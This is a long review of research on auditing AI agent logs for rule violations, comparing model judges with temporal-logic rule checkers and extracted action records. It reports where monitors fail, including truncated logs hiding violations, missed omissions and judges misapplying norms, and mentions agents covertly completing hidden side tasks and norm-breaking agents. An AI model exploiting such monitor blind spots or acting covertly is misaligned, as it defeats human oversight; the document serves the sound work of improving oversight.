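Mohammadi's results come from short runs with one inserted fault each, and the trajectory was already divided into thoughts, tool calls and results. The norms were a written procedure, and models gave all the verdicts except the rule program's. That program caught every fault of four types but had no rule for the other two. An extra rule requiring the calls to follow a set order caught the wrong lookups, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that the original program had passed. The step-checking model also did worse on real runs. When Qwen2.5 14B drove the agent, the program found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped early. The step-checking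 model flagged only 6 of them, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi inserted.

The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 percent. At that rate, if 5 percent of an organisation's runs were faulty, only 55 percent of the judge's flags would be correct.

A model judge also flagged too much outside this test. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used one in a simulated flight-booking service for policies that call for interpretation, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed a booking. In 207 instances that people also checked, the judge flagged 77 percent and people flagged 20 percent. The judge missed only 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms, so about three in four of its flags were wrong. Mishra and colleagues later rescored their results with fixed checks.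 Their judge was too strict, whereas GPT-4 was too lenient in the household stories, so an overseer can't assume that model judges generally err in one direction.

### Newer models and real agent logs

*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models on 7,369 trajectories from six safety benchmarks. The general-purpose models received the full log and a general instruction to decide whether the agent's behaviour was safe, with no specific policy and no extraction of either the behaviour or the norm. Among these models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average F1 for unsafe runs, at 84 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 83.

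For comparison, a judge that flagged every run would average about 80, because unsafe runs outnumber safe ones and one benchmark contains no safe runs. Performance also varied widely. GPT-5.4 scored 97 on a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, but 56 on OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real browsers, files and messaging tools. Flagging every run there would have scored 79. A score of 56 means GPT-5.4 missed at least two in five of the unsafe runs.

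Missing actions remain especially hard to spot. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that failed to do something safety required, such as removing a secret key after using it. They gave 14 models each task with the agent's complete trajectory and asked for every obligation the agent had left unfulfilled. Half of the 240 trajectories had at least one unfulfilled obligation, and those trajectories averaged almost three each. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest recall, at only 49 percent. No general model or existing guard model got the complete list right in more than 10 percent of the trajectories.

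The models did worse when an obligation arose early in the run and when several were open at once. Records could help with both problems. If a record shows that the agent created an unencrypted file and has no later entry for deleting it, the omission is easy to find. But the models also had to work out the agent's obligations, because they weren't given a list. The experiment does not distinguish failures to find the relevant action from failures to recognise the obligation it created. Two experienced engineers, working independently, agreed on the complete set of obligations in 82 percent of cases, so the obligations were sometimes debatable.

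Training on 40,000 synthetic examples helped, but the model that Feng and colleagues trained still reached only 58 percent recall and gave the complete list in only 22 percent of trajectories. It read unprocessed logs, so extraction would have to match this improvement too.

### When the trajectory is too long

Some judge models cannot process the whole log. Jiang and colleagues gave several specialised safety models input limits ranging from about 6,500 tokens of agent activity to 30,000 tokens of transcript. When a log exceeded the limit, a program replaced the middle with a marker and kept roughly equal amounts from the beginning and end. This is a sensible way to shorten a log, because the opening request and the final actions often both matter to the verdict.

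Cutting the middle out of a log is risky for norms that depend on order. Suppose an agent verifies a customer's identity in the middle of a long run and issues a refund at the end. The judge's input then contains the refund but not the verification, so the judge cannot tell whether the agent skipped the check or the program removed it. If the violation is in the removed part, the judge never sees it. Jiang and colleagues' results do not isolate the effect of cutting, because the judges also differ in training and instructions. Many of the logs were short anyway, with an average of about 4,000 tokens in one of the benchmarks.

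A judge can instead read the run through a moving window. In Ye and Steinhardt's norm-enforcement experiments, GPT-5 mini used a three-round window that included the agents' reasoning. The windows together covered the entire run, but the judge could not base any single verdict on conduct spread over more than three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt compared this judge with GPT-5.4, which read full transcripts and followed detailed criteria. GPT-5.4 also flagged 88 to 97 percent of the agents that the small judge flagged, depending on the simulation. The small judge found 76 to 80 percent of the violators that GPT-5.4 found. This is a strong result for a cheap judge with plain-language norms and no extraction, but it measures only agreement between two models. The models differed in capability and instructions as well as in how much they read, so the window may not explain the misses.

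### Are the errors about facts or norms?

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to separate errors in perception from errors in reasoning about norms. It showed models first-person video clips of social situations, such as a hiking partner stuck in mud, and asked them to choose the most appropriate next action and the best justification for it. The best model got both right 54 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Rezaei and colleagues then read the models' reasoning on 100 representative tasks. More than 70 percent of the errors came from reasoning about norms, and less than 25 percent from misperceiving the scene. The models often misjudged which actions were acceptable, or which norm should take priority when two conflicted.

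If the same proportions held for agent logs, perfect extraction could prevent at most about a quarter of the errors, but they may not hold. Rezaei and colleagues asked what someone should do next and left the norms unstated, while an auditor usually asks whether an agent broke a written rule. Company rules also tend to be more explicit than good manners, and a log of thousands of lines may be harder to read than a short clip.

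The same experiment roughly tests the effect of replacing raw evidence with a description. In one condition, the models read Gemini 1.5 Flash's detailed description of each clip instead of watching it. GPT-4o's score fell from 40 to 21 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 45 to 31 percent. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to details that language captures poorly, such as spatial relationships and visible emotions. A tool-call log loses less when it is converted to a record, because it is already text. Still, o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 42 percent from the descriptions, slightly more than GPT-4o did from the videos, so better reasoning can make up for poorer evidence.

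Models also judged better when they had help with the norms. When Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o five examples from similar situations, its score rose from 40 to 49 percent, while randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41. In related work on agent logs, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to pick the relevant policies from a library before judging. Its average F1 was 88, compared with 86 for a version trained without that step. A judge that applies the wrong policy can reach the wrong verdict even if it understands both the policy and the run.

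Some errors persist even when the judge has the right policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a trajectory in which an agent republished copyrighted material from a public-health website. A DeepSeek model judged the run safe all three times under the original policy, but unsafe under two rewordings with the same meaning. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on the logic of norms, with no trajectory to judge. Even the best models were inconsistent on simple inferences, such as that an obligatory act is permitted, and had particular difficulty with negation. Extracting records of the agent's behaviour would not fix either problem if a model still reads the norm and gives the verdict.

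## Does extraction help when a rule checker gives the verdict?

If models misapply norms even when they know the facts, an overseer can have the model only read the log and let a program apply the norm. This arrangement did better than direct judging in the experiment that tested it most directly. But the norms in that experiment suited the program, and the same program produced the answer key, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

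### Linear temporal logic

Much of this work writes norms in LTL, which treats a run as a sequence of steps. At each step, every proposition on a fixed list is either true or false. The connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→) combine propositions within a step, and four operators relate one step to others:

- Next, ○p: p is true at the next step.
- Until, p U q: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
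- Eventually, ◇p: p is true now or at some later step.
- Always, □p: p is true now and at every later step.

Take the norm from the refund example, "no refund over $100 before identity is verified". Let r mean that the agent issues a refund over $100 at this step, and v that the customer passes an identity check at this step. The obvious translation, ¬r U v, is too strict. "Until" requires v to happen sooner or later, so the agent would have to verify even a customer who never asks for a refund. The norm needs a second way to comply:

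(¬r U v) ∨ □¬r

Either the agent issues no large refund until an identity check succeeds, or it never issues one at all.

LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, but a log is finite. Alamdari and colleagues therefore base the verdict on the log's possible continuations. The norm is violated if every continuation breaks the formula, satisfied if every continuation fulfils it, and undecided otherwise. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, by Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, defines monitoring the same way. Some norms can never receive all three verdicts. A finite log cannot satisfy □¬r, because a refund could always come next, and it cannot violate ◇paid, as with the invoice rule.

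An auditor usually examines a finished run. A version of the logic for finite sequences gives a verdict on every norm at the last step, so failing to pay an invoice by then counts as a violation. This makes sense if the run was the agent's last chance to pay, but if the agent could still pay in another run the next day, "undecided" is the better verdict.

### Following a norm through the log

A program can reach these verdicts by progression, which means rewriting the formula after every step so that it states what the rest of the run must fulfil. The program splits each operator into a part about the current step and a part about later ones:

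- ○p becomes p.
- □p becomes (p now) ∧ □p.
- ◇p becomes (p now) ∨ ◇p.
- p U q becomes (q now) ∨ ((p now) ∧ (p U q)).

It then replaces the "now" parts with true or false and simplifies the formula. The agent has violated the norm if the formula reduces to false, and has satisfied it if the formula reduces to true. Otherwise, the verdict is undecided.

In the refund example, the agent looked up the order, refunded $180 and only then checked the customer's identity. The formula changes as follows:

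| Step | r | v | ¬r U v becomes | □¬r becomes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | false | false | false ∨ (true ∧ (¬r U v)), which is ¬r U v | true ∧ □¬r, which is □¬r | undecided |
| Refund $180 | true | false | false ∨ (false ∧ (¬r U v)), which is false | false ∧ □¬r, which is false | violated |
| Check identity | false | true | stays false | stays false | violated |

The lookup leaves the formula unchanged. The refund makes both halves false, and no later step can change that. If the agent had checked the customer's identity first, v would have made the "until" half true, and the program would have reported, before any refund, that the norm was satisfied.

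The rewritten formula also shows which duties are outstanding. When an invoice arrives, the rule □(invoice → ◇paid) becomes ◇paid ∧ □(invoice → ◇paid). The first part is the duty to pay this invoice, and the second is the rule for future invoices. This could help with omissions, which direct judges often miss, because the duty stays in the formula until a payment removes it.

The more common technique compiles the formula into an automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because it keeps every norm separate and readable. An auditor can also add a norm without rebuilding anything, if it uses only propositions already on the list.

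Progression can report "undecided" when a violation is already certain. Suppose one company rule requires an invoice to be paid eventually and another forbids paying it at all. No continuation can satisfy ◇paid ∧ □¬paid, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. But at every step without a payment, progression returns the same formula, and the program keeps reporting "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that such cases are rare in real specifications.

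### The TRAC experiments

TRAC's program uses a model's labels to progress the formulas. For each verdict, it also keeps a witness that lists the steps where the formula changed, with the agent's inputs and outputs and the labels. A person can use the witness as a set of source links.

Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC in three simulated environments:

- Trucks is a delivery puzzle from a planning competition, in which one truck with four loading areas must deliver 20 packages. It had 27 norms, such as delivering package 2 before package 1 and loading a given package at most once.
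- TextWorld is a text game in which the agent cooks a meal. It had four norms. One required the agent to examine any item in the step after taking it.
- ScienceWorld simulates school science in text, and the agent had to use a thermometer. One of its five norms required the agent to go through a door immediately after opening it.

Several language models acted as the agents. They knew the norms and had instructions to follow them, but sometimes broke them anyway. Alamdari and colleagues then audited the resulting logs in four ways:

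1. A model judge read the log and the norms in plain English, and marked each action as compliant or as a violation of particular norms.
2. The judge also received one to three examples of compliance or violation for each norm.
3. The judge received the examples and, for every step, a list of the propositions that were really true.
4. TRAC used the model only to label propositions, and the program gave the verdict.

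TRAC consistently had the highest F1 score over 40 runs, with the score covering both violations and satisfactions. Even small models used as labellers matched or beat the largest models used as judges. The smallest model tested was Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the largest. Audits could therefore become considerably cheaper, although newer models have since overtaken all of those tested.

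Label accuracy was less uniform. Alamdari and colleagues report it for six models, all of which labelled 98 or 99 percent of propositions correctly in ScienceWorld. They did equally well in TextWorld, except for the small Qwen model, which scored 87 percent. In Trucks, every model scored between 77 and 79 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better in Trucks than models a fraction of its size, so the errors probably had a cause other than weak models. One possible explanation is the labeller's instructions, which were to check whether an action used a certain item or performed a certain act. But several Trucks norms depend on the state of the truck, such as whether a loading area is free, and the labeller can only know that from earlier loading and unloading. TRAC still did better than the judges in Trucks.

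### Having the facts and reasoning over them

Results from the judge that received perfect labels can separate two benefits of extraction. The labels should correct any errors a model judge makes by misreading what happened, but not those it makes by losing track of the order of events it read correctly.

| Source of the facts | Verdict from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the judge's own reading of the log | model judge | frequent errors on both violations and compliance |
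| perfect labels added to the log | model judge | no reliable improvement |
| labels by a model | program | highest F1 |
| perfect labels | program | used as the answer key |

The labels did not reliably improve the judge's score, even though the judge was instructed to treat them as ground truth. In these experiments, most of TRAC's advantage seems to have come from the program's reasoning rather than from the facts alone. If that holds more widely, an overseer who extracts records but leaves the verdict to a model may gain little from the extraction.

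However, the comparison has two weaknesses. The labels were added to the log instead of replacing it, so the judge had more to read, whereas action records are supposed to spare it most of that reading. The judge also had to apply all the norms in a single request. In Trucks, that meant checking 27 norms against every action in a plan that takes more than 50 actions to complete. TRAC's labeller considered one action at a time, so part of TRAC's advantage may come from dividing the work into small requests. A judge that received one norm at a time would have been a fairer comparison.

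### Where model judges lose track

To find out what makes the order of events difficult for model judges, Alamdari and colleagues tested them on artificial logs. Each step described a random combination of an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, so the facts were obvious and the judge could not guess them from experience, as it might guess that payment follows an invoice. Half the logs followed the rule, so guessing would be right half the time.

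The simple rule was ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), meaning that A must happen at some point and B at a later step. The complex rule was a tree with 16 alternative paths, each requiring several events in a set order.

| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | smaller models declined from about 10 steps and fell almost to guessing; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models declined too |
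| Number of norms, from 1 to 20 | smaller models declined markedly | frontier models declined too |
| Number of things described at each step | smaller models declined; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models declined too |

These results fit the failures in the three environments, but they don't fully separate the causes. The logs grew longer as the distance between events increased, so length may account for some of the decline. The distance between events also varied in the complex-rule test with several norms. It was about 23 steps with one norm, 117 with five and 40 with twenty.

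The refund norm is about as easy as the simple rule, and a frontier model should be able to apply it to a clean log without help. A rule checker is likely to help most when the judge is a small model, when many norms apply at once, or when a norm allows several sequences of events.

Alamdari and colleagues gave the judges seven kinds of rule in loose English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula attached. No version reliably made the judges more accurate across models and rules. Formalising a norm seems to help when a program evaluates the formula, but not when a model only reads it.

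### How the answer key favours TRAC

TRAC's own program produced the answer key for the three environments, using the same formulas and perfect labels from the simulator, so TRAC could lose points only through labelling errors. The judges read the norms in English and also lost points wherever the English and the formula differed. A program converted the Trucks norms from the competition's formal preferences, but Alamdari and colleagues translated the TextWorld and ScienceWorld norms by hand.

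Such differences are easy to introduce. One of the seven rules in the test of wording forbids a fox from appearing after a square until a circle appears. Most readers would not take this to mean that a circle must appear, but the formula, □(square → (¬fox U circle)), requires one, for the same reason that ¬r U v would require every customer to be verified. Only the precise English version includes this requirement.

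The scoring also depended on conventions about when a violation occurs. In TextWorld, the agent could take the knife only if it would cut something within the next four steps. If it didn't, the auditor had to report the violation at the fourth step. A judge that reported it at the step when the agent took the knife would have identified the broken norm but given the wrong step.

Once a formula becomes false it stays false, so to detect repeated violations, the experiments used a version of TRAC that restarts the formula after every violation or satisfaction. Restarting also discards the history. For example, the norm that a package may be loaded at most once can be written as □(load → ○□¬load). The second loading violates the norm, and TRAC restarts the formula. It then treats the third loading as the first, although a person would count another violation.

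Restarting the refund formula could cause a false alarm. A successful identity check satisfies the formula, so the program restarts it. When the agent issues the refund at the next step, the new formula has no record of the check. A designer can avoid this by using a proposition that stays true, "the customer is verified", and writing the norm as □(r → verified). The labeller must then carry the result of the check forward from earlier steps.

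Alamdari and colleagues also prove that TRAC is sound, meaning that if it reports a violation, no continuation of the run can fulfil the formula, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation can break the formula. The proof assumes a labeller that assigns every relevant proposition and no wrong ones. None of the models met that condition in any environment, and labelling errors can lead a sound program to a false verdict. The proof also doesn't show that the formula expresses what the organisation meant by the norm.

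Finally, the norms were ones that LTL handles well, such as "A before B", "never C" and "D at the next step". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that vague requirements are hard to formalise and that choosing which propositions to label can be difficult. One of their examples requires a customer-service agent to greet the customer warmly and give its identification number before saying anything else. A program can check whether the greeting came first, but a model still has to judge whether it was warm. The more a norm relies on words like "warmly", "misleading" or "reasonable", the more the verdict depends on the labeller's judgement.

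### Rules over recorded tool calls

When a norm concerns only tool calls, an auditor may not need a model to label anything. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), each record contains a tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run. The norms are formulas over these records, and a program gives the verdict.

AgentLTL also allows variables in formulas, so a single norm can require every large refund to follow an identity check on the same customer, and the program tests it for each customer in the log. Plain LTL needs a separate proposition for each customer. For the same reason, the Trucks list contained 12 copies of the norm against loading a package twice, each for a different package.

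Besides a verdict on each norm, the program calculates an overall compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated norms ÷ total weight of all the norms)

The score is convenient for comparing agents but can mislead an auditor. If the refund norm were one of ten equally weighted norms, an agent that broke only that one would score 0.9. The individual verdicts matter more than the total, unless the weights reflect how serious each violation is.

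Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of workflow that required 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools had neutral names and performed simple arithmetic, so success depended on following the procedure. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, the program only scored the finished runs. Every model did worst on the overall order of its calls.

In the second setting, the program blocked a violating call and issued a warning, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. This improved compliance for five of the seven models and raised the share of correct answers by an average of 1.9 percentage points. In the third setting, the program ended the run after three violations of the same norm. This was the worst setting for four models because it left them no chance to recover. Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as the main part of the reward when they trained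 a small Qwen model. On types of task the model had not seen in training, accuracy rose by 38 points and compliance by 17.5.

A program can also intervene before a violation happens. In another experiment, Alamdari and colleagues had TRAC sample possible sequences for an agent's next three steps. If a violation looked likely, the system chose a safer sample, reminded the agent of the norm, or let a more cautious model take over. For every model in every environment, at least one of these methods reduced norm violations.

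These results show that a program can check long procedures consistently and that its checks help guide agents. They provide little evidence about whether the program's verdicts are more accurate than a model judge's, because AgentLTL's workflow tests use the formulas themselves to define compliance.

Elkoussy and Perez compare the program with a model judge on a different task, in which agents answered questions about where to find functions and classes in 16 software projects. The norm was that an answer must rest on what the agent had looked up. The program extracted every identifier, file path and number from the answer and checked that each appeared in some tool result. The judge, a DeepSeek model, read the whole run and decided whether the evidence supported every factual claim.

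The model and the program test different things, so the model's verdict is an imperfect check on the program's. In its answer, an agent might name a real file and a real function, both of which appear in the tool results, but wrongly state that the function is in that file. The program would pass this answer even though the evidence does not support it. Even a perfectly consistent program may be testing a simpler norm than the one the auditor cares about.

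### When a model also writes the rules

A rule checker still needs the organisation's policies translated into formulas. In *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), GPT-4o does most of the translation. It extracts individual policies from regulations and company handbooks, along with each policy's scope, term definitions and source reference. It then writes each policy as an LTL rule, splits compound rules, rewrites vague ones so that each proposition is observable, and merges duplicates. Human experts may correct the result.

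When the monitored agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves only the rules for that type of action. It uses tools to decide which propositions are true. With both the behaviour and the norms in structured form, it runs code to check the rules and calculate the verdict.

The calculation is probabilistic, because some of the extracted rules may be wrong. Each rule r has a learned weight θᵣ. The program compares the situation in which the agent takes the action with the same situation without it, and gives each a probability proportional to

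exp(sum of θᵣ over the rules that the situation obeys)

ShieldAgent allows an action if taking it does not lower this probability by more than a set tolerance. Suppose the only relevant rule forbids refunds to unverified customers, and the customer is unverified. If the rule's weight is 2, the refund lowers the probability by 0.76. If the weight is 0.1, the drop is only 0.05, and a tolerance of 0.1 would allow the refund. This makes sense for a safeguard that must avoid blocking too many legitimate actions, but an auditor needs to know about the violation either way. ShieldAgent also lists the rules that the action broke, which would be more useful in an audit than the overall label.

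Chen and colleagues tested the system on web agents in six environments, with attacks designed to make the agents misbehave. It found 90.1 percent of the violated rules, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent, and beat the best earlier safeguard by 11.3 percent. It also needed 64.7 percent fewer queries to commercial models. These are good results for a system that derives its own rules, but the comparison is between complete systems, so the gain could come from the explicit policies, the tools, the logic or all of them together.

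The evidence on automatic translation is mixed. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used models to convert plans into graphs of states and the expected behaviour into linear temporal logic (LTL), and a program to check whether the graphs satisfied the LTL formulas. With GPT-5, the method reached an F1 of 96.3 percent on a simplified set of planning problems, and the formal output almost always had perfect syntax.

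A formula with perfect syntax can still have the wrong meaning. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of models' translations from ordinary language into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. The benchmark covered planning problems, not company policies, so these figures may not apply to norms written in LTL. A mistranslated norm can do more damage than a single wrong label because the rule checker will apply it to every run.

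*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) shows how easily a translation can lose the meaning of an instruction. The system checks plans for household robots before the robots carry them out. A model translates the task into linear temporal logic (LTL), and a program checks the formula's syntax. A model, rather than a rule checker, then judges each action in the plan, using the propositions from the formula and up to five actions on either side.

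In one example, the task is to heat water, add tea and serve. The resulting formula is ◇heat_water ∧ ◇add_tea ∧ ◇serve, which requires all three actions but doesn't specify their order. The model can supply the order from common sense, but a rule checker using the same formula would approve a plan that serves the tea before heating the water.

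## Does extraction help when a model gives the verdict?

A rule checker can't evaluate a norm that depends on words like "warmly" or "misleading", so an overseer may want to extract action records but still leave the verdict to a model. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether these records make the model's verdicts more accurate. A direct test would give one model the same agent runs both as raw logs and as triples for actions, preconditions and effects.

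The closest evidence is mixed. For some norms, a small model judged whether they were broken much more accurately from a written record than from the log. But prose records worked better than structured ones, and most of the advantage over the log disappeared when the model had to list the relevant actions in the log before giving its verdict.

### The missing experiment

A direct test needs three arms, in which the same model judge reads the raw trajectory, only the action records, or both. The runs, norms and instructions would stay the same. Researchers could build the runs as Mohammadi did, by inserting one fault into a clean run, so that they know every correct answer and can compute paired discrimination. The norms should include some that depend on order, totals or omissions, where model judges struggle, and some that a program can't evaluate, because those are the reason for keeping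 a model judge.

The arms also need equal token budgets, because extraction adds a model call. In the ledger experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues, a single check through a ledger used about 34,000 tokens on one benchmark, nearly all of them to write the ledger. Checking the log directly used about 30,100. For a fair comparison, the judge in the raw-log arm should be able to use the other 3,900 tokens for reasoning. When the judge receives both the raw log and the extracted record, the extractor and the judge each read the whole log, so the comparison should be with a judge that reads the raw log twice.

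Such a test need not be very large. If two arms gave different verdicts on 15 percent of runs, about 470 runs would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Three arms would show whether records help, but not why. Each possible cause needs its own comparison:

| Possible cause of a gain | Comparison that would isolate it |
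|---|---|
| The judge reads less text | records against a log that a general-purpose method has cut to the same length |
| The judge has to attend to each step | records against a raw log with an instruction to check or list every step |
| The system does more computation | records against a raw log with the same number of extra reasoning tokens |
| The judge receives more relevant norms | norms found through records against norms found through the raw text, with the judge's view of the behaviour unchanged |
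| Structure itself | triples against prose that states the same facts |

One more arm, with records that people have corrected by hand, would separate the value of the format from the extractor's mistakes.

### Ledgers against raw logs

Nagarajan and colleagues come closest to running this experiment. They had the same model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, give verdicts from either the log of a run or one of several records extracted from it. The 900 runs came from SHADE-Arena, where half of the sampled agents completed a hidden side task while doing their assigned work, and from τ-bench and τ²-bench, which simulate customer service. The researchers extracted only the behaviour and left the norms in plain English.

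The judge also rated how suspicious each run was, from 1 to 10. The metric for these ratings is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen compliant run. Ties count as half, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The prose ledger did significantly better than the log on four of eight sets of policies, and the other four showed no significant difference. The largest gains, of about 0.15, were on policies that described forbidden actions without using the tools' names. The structured ledger was less successful. On SHADE-Arena, four policies required the judge to combine several facts, with these results for three of them and for the average of all four:

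| Input to the 12B judge | No email to anyone the user didn't mention | No unmentioned address in a spreadsheet | No payments totalling over $100 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.591 | 0.642 | 0.924 | 0.706 |
| Prose ledger | 0.840 | 0.637 | 0.965 | 0.777 |
| Structured ledger | 0.727 | 0.514 | 0.969 | 0.705 |
| Script's list of tool calls | 0.480 | 0.719 | 0.797 | 0.624 |

Most of the prose ledger's lead comes from the email policy. That policy requires the judge to compare every recipient with the addresses in the user's messages, and a short account puts those facts close together. On the spreadsheet policy, the judge performed close to chance with the structured ledger.

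The small judge also scored higher with the prose ledger than a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma did with the log, averaging 0.777 against 0.713. The larger model scored 0.080 higher on τ-bench policies that required counting orders or adding up amounts, but an overseer could use a program for those calculations.

This is good evidence that a separate written record can replace the log for some checks. It is weaker evidence about action records, because neither ledger is a set of triples with preconditions and effects. Scripts also computed the correct answers from successful tool results, so the policies concerned facts that a record of actions can preserve. A frontier model might find the same facts in a log without help.

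### Less text or closer attention?

Shorter input alone doesn't explain the ledgers' success. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried LLMLingua-2, a general-purpose tool that shortens text without regard to how it will be used, and it dropped facts the checks depended on. When they trimmed the script's list of tool calls to the structured ledger's median length, the list scored 0.08 lower on average than the ledger in the table above.

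The script was at a disadvantage on SHADE-Arena, whose logs don't record the arguments of tool calls. On the customer-service benchmarks, where the script could read them, the judge did better with the script's list than with either the log or the prose ledger on policies about single actions. But the comparison on τ-bench favours the script, because the version of the log given to the judge omitted the tool calls in half the runs.

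The judge's instructions mattered about as much as its input. The original rating scale mixed two questions, whether the agent had broken the policy and whether it seemed to be acting covertly. Nagarajan and colleagues tried a scale that covered only whether the agent had broken the policy. In a separate test, they kept the original scale but had the judge list the relevant actions in the log before rating the run.

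| Input and instructions | SHADE-Arena, several facts | SHADE-Arena, single action | τ-bench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, listing relevant actions first | 0.772 | 0.894 | 0.909 |
| Prose ledger | 0.780 | 0.882 | 0.921 |
| Log, policy-only scale | 0.760 | 0.905 | 0.865 |
| Prose ledger, policy-only scale | 0.857 | 0.918 | 0.946 |
| Structured ledger, policy-only scale | 0.808 | 0.894 | 0.946 |

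Having the judge list the actions first reduced the prose ledger's lead from 0.071 to 0.008 on the policies that combine several facts, and from 0.151 to 0.012 on the reworded policies. With the policy-only scale, both ledgers did better than the log on those two sets, so the structured form can help a judge that has clear instructions. The fairest comparison for a ledger would be a judge that uses the policy-only scale and also lists the actions.

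A judge that lists the relevant actions is also extracting, but it can see the norm and the log while it does so. Much of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from writing the actions down before judging them, whether or not a separate model writes them. Reusing a stored ledger still takes fewer tokens than rereading the log. Checking eight policies separately on SHADE-Arena took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per run with the ledger, including the tokens used to write it, compared with 240,000 for rereading the log.

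Mohammadi's results also suggest that attention matters, because a judge that had no records but was told to check each step caught every fault that left the reply unchanged. However, a judge that lists or checks every step may also write more before deciding, so neither experiment separates the effect of attention from that of extra computation. A control could have the judge write the same number of tokens without going through the actions, or take a majority vote over several short verdicts.

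### Does structure itself help?

Comparing the two ledgers is the closest we have to a test of whether structure helps on agent logs, and the result favours prose. A different judge, Qwen3.5 9B, also scored higher with the prose ledger than with the structured one on policies that combine several facts (0.648 versus 0.548). Nagarajan and colleagues then trained the ledger-writing models on structured ledgers written by a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the average on those policies rose only from 0.705 to 0.707.

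But the two ledgers differ in content as well as form. The prose ledger may have done better because it covers every action, while the structured one lists only actions that changed something.

*Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) compares text and triples in a more controlled way, though on a different task. In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. An auditor's model judge does something similar when it decides whether a log supports the statement "the agent verified the customer", but NLI doesn't involve norms.

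The system first splits each sentence into simple propositions. "Two young girls are playing soccer in a park while their coach watches" becomes three propositions, about the game, the place and the coach. A model then turns each proposition into triples using a fixed list of 28 relations, such as *CapableOf* for what someone does and *AtLocation* for where something is. The system adds general knowledge, for example that a girl is a child, and a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters gives the answer without seeing the original sentences. For comparison, Boufouss and colleagues trained the same model on the original texts.

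| Test set | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from triples |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI: short captions of pictures | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% |

Using triples lowered scores only slightly on simple captions, but by 9 to 14 points on ANLI, whose premises are longer and whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models. Training the triple-based model on another 600,000 examples raised its ANLI scores by an average of only 0.6 points.

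An extractor can encode the same fact in two ways. "The book was written" and "someone wrote the book" should produce the same triple for the writing. If the premise and the hypothesis use different encodings, the model may not recognise the match. Boufouss and colleagues therefore set a standard form that always uses one relation for whoever performs an action and another for whatever undergoes it. With early versions of their instructions, the extractor still produced triples that reversed the two.

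An auditor could face the same problem if the records call a payment a "credit" and the norm forbids "refunds". A model judge may work out that the two words mean the same thing, but triples give it less context for this. *GraphCompliance* (2025) addresses the problem by turning both the regulation and the situation into graphs. It links each entity in the situation to a broader concept from the regulation before evaluating which requirements apply.

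The triples also lost distinctions that matter in many norms. "Since 1953" and "in 1953" were recorded the same way. The 28 relations had no good way to express "at least three" or "taller than", or to mark a statement as someone's belief or as a possibility. A schema designed for auditing might avoid much of this loss by including slots for times, amounts and claims.

Some of the gap may also come from bad extraction. The model that splits sentences fell into repetitive loops on 7 percent of ANLI sentences, and Boufouss and colleagues did not directly measure the accuracy of the triples. The ANLI results are therefore stronger evidence against this particular extractor and vocabulary than against triples in general.

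The records in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) are closer to what an auditor would want because they contain actions and their effects. For each step, a model compares the screenshots before and after an action and writes down what the action changed. Another model then compares the records from several runs and chooses the best run. However, this second model judges task success and has no norm to apply.

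### The record alone or beside the log?

If the judge sees only the records, it must base every verdict on entries that a person can inspect. Boufouss and colleagues withhold the text for this reason. They argue that a model with access to both would use the graph only where the text was insufficient, so nobody could assume that the triples explained its answer. They also note a drawback of withholding the text, since the judge has no other source to consult when the extractor makes a mistake.

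Showing the judge both the log and the extracted records lets it check one against the other, but it loses the benefit of a shorter input and doesn't reliably improve accuracy. On the picture captions, the model scored 92.1 percent with text and triples, against 91.6 percent with text alone. That half-point gain is smaller than the 1.2-point spread among three training runs of the triple-based model. In the TRAC experiments, adding perfect labels to the log did not reliably improve the model's judgments either.

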